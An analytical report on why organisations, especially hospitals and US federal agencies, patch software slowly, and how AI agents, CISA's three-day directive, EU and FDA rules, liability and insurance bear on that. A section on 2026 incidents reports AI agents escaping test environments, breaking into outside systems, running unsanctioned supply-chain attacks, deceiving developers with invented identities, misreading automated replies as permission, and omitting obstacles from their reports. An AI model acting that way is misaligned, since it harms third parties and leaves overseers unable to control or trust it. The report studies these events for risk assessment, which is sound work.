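Andy Nick, an executive at the security company Tanium, argues in an opinion article for Federal News Network that these officers are slow because they lack the data to say yes quickly without risking their careers, not because they are indifferent or short of money. Tanium sells software for managing and patching computers, and Nick gives no figures on how often failed patches damage careers, but the incentive he describes is easy to understand. If a patch stops the benefits server during working hours, everyone knows within minutes, and the officer is on record as having approved it. If the officer waits, probably nothing happens. If attackers do break in months later, investigators may find several other causes, and the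 attackers take much of the blame.

A hypothetical example shows how this can distort the decision. Suppose patching at once has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs the agency $1 million, while waiting a month has a 1% chance of letting in attackers who do $10 million of damage. On average, patching costs $10,000 and waiting costs $100,000, so the agency should patch. But if managers blame the officer for nine in ten outages and only one in 20 break-ins, the officer's share of the expected cost is $9,000 for patching and $5,000 for waiting.

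Blame for delay can also be severe. Equifax's chief executive and its heads of technology and security all left within weeks of the company disclosing its breach. But an officer who delays one patch by a month is unlikely to cause a breach of that scale.

More capable AI could change this calculation by improving testing. If better testing halved the chance of an outage, the officer's share for patching would fall to $4,500, slightly less than for waiting. The test results would also help the officer defend the decision if something went wrong. The agency could achieve the same effect without AI by promising not to punish officers who follow an agreed test, or by asking for a signature on every delay.

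### Legal duties that stay with people and companies

In the US, the applicant or an attorney, agent or other authorised official must sign any application to sell a new drug (21 CFR 314.50) or vaccine (21 CFR 601.2). On the standard form, the signatory certifies that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, under a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime. An electronic signature must belong to one individual (21 CFR 11.100), so a company can't get one for its AI agent. In the EU, a named "qualified person" must certify each batch of a medicine before the company sells it.

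None of these rules prohibits AI from drafting the application or sets how long the signatory must spend reading it. A director who signs for tens of thousands of pages already relies on colleagues and could also come to rely on an AI checker, but will want to know how often it misses an error. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that executives with the power to prevent a breach of food and drug law can be criminally liable for it, even if they took no part in it.

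For software and connected devices, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duties on manufacturers.

| Provision | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | Assess the product's security risks and handle its flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years |
| Article 14 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
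| Annex I, Part I | Sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, where applicable, turn on automatic security updates by default |
| Annex I, Part II | Fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from new features |

Under Article 64, a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act covers the hospital's routers, door locks and office software, but not its pumps, because the EU regulates medical devices separately.

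An agent could watch for attacks and draft the 24-hour warning. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, but the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited flaws. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), manufacturers therefore have to use their own records to prove when they became aware. An agent's detailed logs might show that the company reported promptly, or that it had known about the attack for three days before reporting it.

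### Who pays when an agent's change causes harm

Suppose an agent installs a patch overnight, and the patch cuts a hospital off from its drug records. The hospital has to cancel operations and loses $2 million, which the agent can't pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A patient harmed by the hospital's outage would probably claim against the hospital, just as if a technician had made the mistake.

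The hospital could try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, but software suppliers' standard terms usually exclude indirect losses and cap the rest at roughly what the customer has paid, often over the past year. A hospital that pays $50,000 a year would bear nearly all of the $2 million. A court may set the cap aside if the supplier was grossly negligent, but this means years of litigation. Delta Air Lines alleges gross negligence in its lawsuit over the CrowdStrike outage.

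Employers also pay for most of their employees' mistakes, so an agent doesn't expose the hospital to a new kind of risk. But identical copies of an agent could make the same mistake at hundreds of hospitals on the same night. An insurer can spread the cost of unrelated accidents across its customers, but it could go bankrupt if they all had the same accident at once.

Insurance terms can encourage faster patching. Chubb, a large insurer, has offered a cyber policy that gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw and then covers a shrinking share of any loss the flaw causes. Other terms may discourage the use of agents. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, so the hospital's cyber policy might still cover a faulty patch, depending on its wording.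 No standard term yet appears to address changes an agent makes unattended. A better agent should eventually be cheaper to insure, but insurers would first need enough claims data to estimate the risk.

People injured by faulty software in the EU are in a stronger position. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability. The manufacturer may also be liable if it failed to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. The directive doesn't cover organisations' lost business, so whether the hospital recovers its $2 million would still depend on its contract.

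### Whether the law blocks security patches

Manufacturers generally don't need the FDA's approval to patch a security flaw in a medical device, though the belief that they do is common enough that the agency has published a fact sheet against it. In guidance from 2016, the FDA describes most changes that fix security flaws as "cybersecurity routine updates and patches", which manufacturers generally don't have to report to the agency, before or after release. The exceptions, according to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), are patches that alter the device's intended use or compromise its safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer still has to validate every change by showing that the patched device works as intended, which can take much longer than writing the patch.

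The FDA's rules can penalise delay. If a flaw poses an unacceptable risk to patients, the 2016 guidance lets the manufacturer avoid a formal report only if, among other conditions, the flaw has caused no deaths or serious harm and the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days and releases a fix within 60. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires makers of new connected devices to plan for patches. They must fix unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, and the most dangerous ones as soon as possible. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* explains that the timetable depends on whether the manufacturer can control the risk.

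Some security changes may still need the FDA's approval. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance* quotes the agency's examples, including changes to authentication or encryption, new ways to connect, and changes to how the device receives updates. A manufacturer that switched from having technicians patch its pumps by cable to having an agent patch them over a network might make the last two of these changes. The law seldom blocks a particular fix, but it can slow a redesign that would make every later fix faster.

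In the EU, manufacturers have worried that a patch might count as a "substantial modification", which would require them to assess the product again. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act's main duties apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A manufacturer might therefore leave an old product unpatched to avoid those duties.

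That fear is mostly mistaken. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 indicated that security updates are generally not substantial modifications, according to the compliance guide Sorena. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed the final version, published in July, for reducing the risk that routine fixes bring heavy compliance work. The coalition represents companies that had asked for this change, so its approval suggests that manufacturers now have less reason to hold back patches.

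Neither the FDA's guidance nor the Commission's is binding. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise waiting even when a regulator would not object. AI could help by finding the relevant rule and drafting an explanation of why a patch is routine. It can do less about a support contract that forbids the hospital from altering the pumps itself.

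### The argument for continuous certification

In *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), Mayoral-Vilches makes a different complaint about the Cyber Resilience Act. He considers it well designed for the world its drafters knew, but argues that AI agents will make its certificates meaningless. A manufacturer assesses a product when it goes on sale and has to repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. In his view, this works only under four assumptions:

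- finding flaws takes scarce human skill
- the manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale
- attacks are rare and noticeable enough to report
- fixes keep pace with the discovery of flaws.

He thinks the Act can still work if the first assumption fails. If agents find far more flaws, manufacturers can fix the most dangerous first and document their reasons, which the Act allows. But he sees no similar solution if the other three fail. A product may have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, yet an agent may find one a week later for about $100 per attempt. The product hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new assessment. If agents probe every device constantly, signs of attack will be everywhere or too faint to notice. And scheduled updates will be too slow if attackers need only hours.

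Mayoral-Vilches wants certification to become continuous. An agent would keep attacking the product with current methods and report the flaws it found for repair. The certificate would show that the product was under this kind of protection, rather than that it had once passed a test. Regulators would also define how capable an attacker the product must withstand, and update that standard as AI improved.

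His company would benefit if the law required such an agent, since it makes the one he tested on the two robots. In those tests, the agent cut the share of goals that attackers achieved from 79% to 14% on the humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the lawn mower. But the humanoids all had the same built-in encryption keys, and the mower had a maintenance service that let anyone in without a password. A competent assessor should have found both problems before the robots went on sale. The tests support the use of a defensive agent, but they don't show that a good certificate expires within weeks. He also misreports the hacking contest's 54.3% as a share of vulnerabilities, when it is a share of teams.

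The Act is also less static than Mayoral-Vilches suggests, since manufacturers must keep handling flaws and updating their risk assessment throughout the support period. He acknowledges that the defensive agent needs human supervision, that attackers can target it, and that small manufacturers may struggle to pay for one. Regulators would also have to decide what happens when a certificate lapses, because a hospital, for example, can hardly remove its door locks when the agent finds a serious flaw in them.

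Mayoral-Vilches is right, though, that a product's having no known flaws means less when anyone can search for new ones cheaply. Manufacturers could use agents to retest products every week and report the results to a person, without making the certificate depend on those results. He also makes testable predictions. For example, he expects an EU body to propose some way to take attackers' growing capability into account, and accepts that he will have been wrong if none has by the end of 2028.

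### What would justify letting an agent work alone

A hospital can ask for evidence that an agent seldom makes mistakes, and for safeguards that limit the damage when it does, so it doesn't have to trust the agent the way it trusts a colleague.

| What the hospital could ask for | Whether better AI helps |
|---|---|
| A record of many similar changes with few failures | Partly: failures should become rarer, but each new version needs its own record |
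| A log of every command, kept where the agent can't alter it | A little: AI can search the log, but someone else has to keep it |
| A tested way to undo each change | Partly: AI can plan and rehearse this, but the equipment has to allow it |
| Accounts that reach only the machines the agent looks after | Perhaps not: a more capable agent may be better at getting round the limits |

By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need 3,000 unattended changes without a serious failure to be confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes seriously wrong. If its agent makes 300 changes a month, that would take ten months, and the supplier may have replaced the underlying model by then. Pooling results from 100 similar hospitals would cut the wait to about three days.

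A newer model isn't always more trustworthy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models more often omitted obstacles from reports on their work. In early tests, they were also easier to persuade to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since adjusted the models' limits and is investigating the omissions.

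The hospital also needs a log that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for cheating, which it defines as acting outside the scope of the task. Every model in these tests tried to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. A separate system that records the agent's commands would capture some of what the agent leaves out, but someone would still have to read the log.

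Undoing a change can restore a server, but it can't take back stolen records or a wrong dose. A hospital could therefore reasonably let an agent patch office computers on its own long before letting it do the same on the pump server, even if the agent were equally good at both.

### Agents that went beyond their authority in 2026

Hospitals had new reasons for caution in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests it believed were isolated from the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site and reached non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being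 told not to* (2026) lists all three incidents.

AISI also had an incident. It reports that it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks and that some of the agents' activity reached the real internet. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in these tests. AISI says one possible cause is that the agents had internet access but no clear instructions about how they were allowed to use it.

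AISI then tested the behaviour deliberately in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), using another AI model to simulate the outside world so that nothing real was at risk. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra went outside the scope of its security task and carried out a full supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

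AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, but unlike the older models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A hospital whose agent sends permission requests to an unattended inbox could have the same problem.

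The result doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, however, reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Both findings may be true, since an agent can be careful with office files and reckless during a hacking exercise, and work on a hospital's security includes both kinds of task.

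Developers can train agents to respect limits. OpenAI tested this by surrounding a hard task with easy targets that were out of bounds. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's specialised security model attacked those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. When the test included safety instructions, the new model attacked none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI both trained the model and designed the test. Even at 0.07%, an agent given ten tasks a day at each of 100 hospitals would commit about five violations a week. The true number would probably be lower, because routine patching should involve fewer easy out-of-bounds targets than a test built around them.

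In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to news reports that said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had "gone rogue". They argue that this wording shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. On their account, much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain agents, which any organisation can improve without better AI. But a small hospital is less able to contain an agent than OpenAI, which failed to contain one.

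### How capability can make hospitals less willing

A better agent may make fewer mistakes but do more harm with each one. Suppose a weak agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 100 and damages one computer each time. A strong agent exceeds its authority in only one task out of 1,000 but can reach all 300 of the hospital's office computers. For every 1,000 tasks, the weak agent damages ten computers and the strong one 300. The hospital might sensibly give the strong agent less access, even though it is ten times more reliable.

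Recent tests suggest that the strongest models can get past security controls that stopped an earlier model. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a senior NCSC official's warning that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or escape the notice of a capable security team. Small hospitals seldom have such a team. The official also advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Hospitals therefore have more reason both to let agents patch quickly and to fear what those agents could do.

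### Why developers restrict their strongest models

Developers are also reluctant to grant access. Anthropic says it can't release models like Mythos Preview to everyone until it has safeguards that stop misuse without blocking useful work, and that as far as it knows, no developer has them. Such safeguards are difficult to build because a defender checking whether a flaw is real may make the same request as an attacker who wants to exploit it.

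The main developers now sell access in tiers. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security teams, with fewer automatic blocks than the public version. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels, one for general defensive work and one for approved researchers who test attacks. OpenAI first released its specialised model to a small group within the second level, and by default the model accepts requests only from approved networks.

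Defenders outside these programmes get a weaker service. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had found that leading models often refused their requests. OpenAI tightened the default limits further in its public release of GPT-6.2, and it accepts that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra is nonetheless more capable, and in an internal test on recent browser flaws it ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

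PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* takes the opposite view of the same release. It argues that OpenAI began openly selling what it had restricted two weeks earlier, so banks must assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. This argument overlooks the stricter limits, although those limits can fail and attackers need to get past them only once.

Restrictions make sense if attackers can't get similar capability elsewhere, but in mid-2026 they could get some of it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an official British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. On 41 recent browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so on about 20. But it broke all the way through a weakly defended simulated network in one attempt out of ten. A small hospital with poor defences may therefore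 already face capable attackers while it waits for approval to use the best tools.

Governments can also take access away. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers lost access without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. A hospital that relied on such a model for all its patching would have needed another way to patch its systems for nearly three weeks.

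The restrictions matter less for installing patches than for finding flaws, because an agent can install a vendor's patch without being able to write an exploit. The hospital may still need a restricted model, for instance to learn whether an attacker could reach a flaw. If it can't qualify for access, it may be able to hire a company that has access, provided it can afford the fee. OpenAI lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its restricted models into the products and services they sell. The company acknowledges in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization" and relies on these partners to get fixes into use.

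## Whether rules and organisations change as AI improves

An AI system can't authorise a patch to a hospital's pumps, but progress in AI may lead the people who can to do so. Amodei relies on this indirect effect when he suggests that AI could help to reform clinical trials. The effect could arise in four ways. Attacks that use AI, or the fear of them, could lead governments to demand faster patching. Firms or countries that adopt AI quickly could force their rivals to follow. AI could produce better evidence that a change is safe, so cautious officials agree sooner. It could also advise those officials on how to redesign their procedures.

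Fear has had the most visible effect on the rules so far. On 10 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered other federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

### CISA's three-day rule

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey by law. These agencies include the Department of Veterans Affairs and its hospitals. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems that the military and the intelligence agencies run. One reason CISA gives for the directive is that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

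The deadline for each flaw depends on four criteria:

- *Exposure*: outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network.
- *Known exploitation*: the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.
- *Automation*: attackers can automate every step needed to exploit it.
- *Total control*: a successful attacker gains complete rather than partial control of the system.

For each catalogued flaw, CISA publishes every answer except the one on exposure, which each agency has to work out for its own systems. The table condenses the 16 possible combinations of answers in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

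| Criteria the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other | 14 days |
| Exposure, with either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Automation and total control | 60 days |
| Exposure alone, or automation alone | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw in the three-day group is known to be exploited and gives total control, agencies must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

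*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that the deadlines are in calendar days and that agencies can disable a system or disconnect it from the internet instead of fixing it. Disconnecting a system can also change the deadline, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. For example, suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in an attack they can automate, but the flaw gives them only partial control. An agency has three days to fix the flaw on an exposed system, but 14 days once it has disconnected the system. If the flaw gives total control, the deadline is three days in both cases.

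Agencies that would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch can ask CISA about an exception, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it. CISA treats systems deep inside a network as less urgent because attackers there mostly use valid passwords and weak settings rather than software flaws, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) explains. Agencies had to start revising their policies at once and meet the deadlines within 180 days, by 7 December 2026.

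The directive also lets agencies delay fixing less urgent flaws. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. A CISA official said this should free up time for urgent flaws.

The automation criterion links the deadlines to attackers' abilities. If AI lets attackers automate more kinds of attack, CISA can record this in its published answers, and many deadlines will shorten without anyone amending the directive. But the agencies would lose some of the time they had gained, because a flaw can never wait for an upgrade if attackers can exploit it automatically. In the extreme case where AI let attackers exploit every flaw automatically, the large agency would have at most 60 days to fix the 60% of flaws it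 can now put off.

### What agencies still need to meet the deadline

A legal deadline makes delay harder to justify, because a security officer who used to postpone a patch now has to explain why the agency missed the deadline. How much this matters depends on the consequences. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the 2021 directive that this one replaces did not penalise agencies for missing deadlines.

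The directive supplies no technicians, tests or equipment records. Suppose an agency has ten technicians who can each repair 20 servers a day. In three days they can repair 600. If the flaw affects 1,500 servers, they need seven and a half days, unless the agency hires help, automates the work or disconnects some of the servers. Better information about flaws doesn't add repair capacity either. ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports on CISA's plan to improve the public catalogue of flaws, which had gained more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September. One consultant said a cleaner catalogue "doesn't make anyone's patching backlog smaller".

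AI agents could supply some of the missing labour, particularly for checking whether attackers have broken in. Under CISA's guidance, as Covington's blog summarises it, agencies should decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether they need this check, collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and report their findings within 72. Some evidence disappears when a machine restarts, so staff have to copy it before they patch. An agent with the right access could copy the memory of hundreds of machines overnight and draft the report. The rule therefore gives agencies a stronger reason to adopt such agents, even though it doesn't mention them.

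CISA began setting three-day deadlines before December. In October, two severe flaws became public in PHP, a programming language used by as many as 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation released a patch on 21 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October. Amazon had recorded the first attempts to exploit them on 17 October, so an agency could meet the deadline and still be open to attack for 12 days after those attempts. Most early attempts seem to have failed. The security company CrowdStrike said on 23 October that it had not seen one succeed.

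As with Log4j, many agencies probably had to start by finding out where they used PHP. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that it is unclear how many federal systems might use PHP. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, an engineer at a security company said agencies could meet the deadline "with the right resources", but he expected old versions of PHP, and the software that depends on them, to cause the most trouble.

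Setting a deadline also doesn't make a patch available. In the first week of October, attackers combined three flaws to break into a fully updated Ivanti Connect Secure device, which organisations use to let staff log in remotely. When CISA set a three-day deadline for one of these flaws on 13 October, another still had no patch, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. Ivanti later fixed that flaw. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA listed it on Friday 30 October with a deadline of Monday 2 November. By then, attackers had known how to use it for about four weeks. Wiley Rein calls the directive's deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that its guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch.

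Neither CISA nor the agencies appear to have published figures on how often agencies meet the new deadlines. The best data on the PHP flaws cover the whole internet, where the directive mostly doesn't apply. Nearly a week after the flaws were disclosed, about a quarter of the PHP services that revealed their version were running a fixed one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The true share may be higher, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. Patching surged for two days and then fell sharply. Most of the servers still ran a version that had received no updates for four years.

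### Why the federal rule could change quickly

CISA's previous directive normally gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws on its list, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA cut that to three days for the worst flaws two months after a jump in AI capability, which is good evidence that a government can react quickly.

The directive soon affected another set of rules. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make new rules on handling flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved those dates forward to 7 December 2026 and 7 March 2027. Once the grace period ends, it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. FedRAMP had first proposed the rules in August 2025, so the alarm over AI sped up a change that officials already wanted.

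CISA could also act quickly because Congress had long ago authorised the Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part, to issue such orders. The US health department has no similar power over private hospitals. In January 2025 it proposed security rules that would require them to patch critical flaws within 15 days, but it had to publish a draft and invite comments. It estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. Hospital groups asked the government to withdraw the proposal, and a year later the rules had still not been adopted. The proposal came out before the 2026 models, so hospitals might react differently now, but the department would still have to follow the same procedure.

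Organisations that the directive doesn't bind, such as private hospitals, may follow it even without new laws. CISA (2026) recommends its approach to other organisations, and *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that insurers may adopt the deadline as a benchmark. If more insurers reduced payouts to customers who patch late, as Chubb has done in one policy, private hospitals would have a financial reason to meet the deadline.

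AI can also alarm people into fixing a flaw by showing that it is more dangerous than they thought. The PHP maintainers had known of the two flaws for about two years but left them unfixed because there seemed to be no practical way to exploit them, according to UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In 2026, specialists used an AI model to find a way, and a patch followed without the need for a new rule.

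The directive is evidence that AI progress can change rules, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes defenders safer. The officials acted because they expected attackers to become faster. If attackers now need a fifth of the time they needed before, agencies that cut their own time from 14 days to three are slightly worse off than before.

### AI evidence and advice

Officials who fear an attack may accept more risk from a rushed patch. Better evidence could instead reduce that risk, which would help where uncertainty makes officials hesitate.

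Since December 2022, US law has let one FDA approval cover many later changes to a medical device. The FDA approves a plan for the changes, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without applying again, as long as it carries out the tests in the plan. A pump manufacturer could use AI to write such a plan, run the tests and check the results, which could save more time than using AI to draft a separate application for every change. However, Congress had to pass a law to allow this, and the FDA has to accept each plan. FDA staff who use AI in their own reviews may become more willing to trust evidence produced with AI, or less willing if they have seen the agency's AI assistant invent studies.

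Better testing also reveals more reasons to refuse approval. If an AI system discovers that a new pump sometimes delivers the wrong dose, approval will rightly take longer.

AI advice could help where a procedure survives mainly because nobody has examined it. Suppose a hospital committee meets every two weeks to approve changes to computers, so the average request waits a week. An AI system reads ten years of minutes and finds that seven in ten requests are for changes to office computers, and that the committee has never rejected one of these. It suggests that the technician approve them alone. That would save an average of a week on most changes, even if nobody worked faster.

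The committee would still have to vote to give up some of its power. Its members might agree at once, or they might suspect that the rule has deterred reckless requests, which would not appear in the minutes. Sensible advice may not be enough to bring about change. Equifax had such advice from its auditors for years before its breach. No hospital or agency appears to have published a case in which it shortened its approvals because of advice from an AI system, so this part of the claim remains unproven.

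### Competition and the spread of AI through firms

Competition may explain part of the growth in firms' use of AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

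Capability appears to have grown much faster than adoption in some areas. The number of flaws Mozilla found in Firefox rose more than tenfold, while the Census figure for the share of US firms using AI grew by about a fifth over a longer period. This comparison slightly understates adoption, because a share of 18% can't grow tenfold and a firm counts once whether it uses a chatbot or a team of agents. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of US firms in early 2031. That could happen sooner, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then speed up.

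Neither survey measures how well AI protects anyone. Both would count a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot as a user of AI, but not a hospital that installs a patch written by an AI system, although the patch makes its patients safer. Large firms that scale up agents may become easier to attack for a while, because each agent needs accounts and access that an intruder could take over. A more useful survey would measure the share of affected machines each organisation had patched after 3, 14 and 60 days. Verizon's figures come closest to this, and they got worse in 2025.

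Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, expects the pressure to become much stronger. In a 2024 interview on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, he argued that AI capable of doing nearly all human work could make economies grow many times faster than today, and that a country that kept such AI out would soon fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. On this view, regulation could hold AI back for long only if all the major powers agreed to it and kept to the agreement.

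The argument depends on how soon a change pays for itself. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $2 million on new equipment, training and legal work before agents could patch most of its systems. If delays currently cost it $100,000 a year, the change would take 20 years to pay off, and managers would be right not to make it. If better AI raised that cost to $5 million a year, through more frequent attacks and larger missed savings, the change would pay off in about five months. An obstacle that has lasted for decades could therefore disappear quickly once AI is good enough.

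### Why large gains may not be enough

This calculation assumes that the hospital bears the whole cost of delay. If patients and other organisations bear 90% of it, the hospital saves only $500,000 a year, and the change takes four years to pay off. Patients suffer when thieves publish their records, and attackers may use a hijacked server against other companies without its owner noticing. More capable AI raises the total cost of delay but not the share that the owner pays. Governments could shift more of the cost to owners through fines, liability or insurance rules, but then the speed of change depends on how quickly they pass those laws.

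Other people gain from the present arrangements. A supplier may earn money from a maintenance contract that forbids the hospital to change its own pumps. A department may want to keep control of its systems. As the gains from change grow, reformers can offer such opponents more compensation, but they can also ask for more, and they may have a legal right to refuse.

People may also refuse because they don't want an AI system to make certain decisions, whatever it saves. Nurses could insist that a person approve every change to equipment that delivers drugs, and voters could support them. They might change their minds if an AI system built up a good record, but a hospital that ignored them would be removing a safeguard they had chosen to keep.

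Rivalry between countries has not always overcome such objections. When Russia registered its COVID vaccine before the final trial, the FDA still waited for Moderna's trial results. Most European countries have grown almost no genetically modified crops for decades, although farmers elsewhere grow them widely. Shulman could fairly reply that the gains in these cases were tiny compared with those from AI that can do almost any job. But his argument would then depend on AI much more capable than today's, while hospitals need protection now.

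Rivalry can also weaken defence directly, because governments want to keep some software flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency hid a flaw in Windows for years to use it for spying. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used that tool to disrupt about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

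This shock led the government to inspect hospitals' security, but the hospitals still changed slowly. In April 2018, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that all 200 trusts assessed since the attack had failed to meet a government-backed security standard. The standard was demanding, and some trusts came close to meeting it, but some had failed only because they still hadn't installed patches.

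### How to tell slow change from a permanent limit

Verizon's 43-day median for patching known exploited vulnerabilities could mean that institutions are merely slow or that they have reached a limit. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the same organisations through several generations of AI models and record the time spent waiting for approval separately from the time spent on hands-on work.

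Suppose the median wait in a group of hospitals falls from 35 days to 22, then 14, then nine. The wait shrinks by more than a third each time, which suggests that rules and organisations are changing, though slowly. If it instead falls from 35 days to 22, then 18, then 17, it seems to be approaching a minimum that better AI does little to lower.

Researchers could then compare these hospitals with similar ones that let agents install routine patches without asking. If the wait in the second group fell well below 17 days and failures didn't increase, the floor came from a rule that the first group could change. If the wait also stopped falling near 17 days, the cause would more likely be something that delegation can't alter, such as when pumps are free. A limit that survived several generations of models and changes in the rules would be permanent for most practical purposes, though no study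 could prove that it will last forever.

The existing records seem to show a limit on how quickly organisations fix flaws, since the share that Verizon found still open after a week hardly changed from 2022 to 2025. But those records end before the 2026 AI models and CISA's directive.

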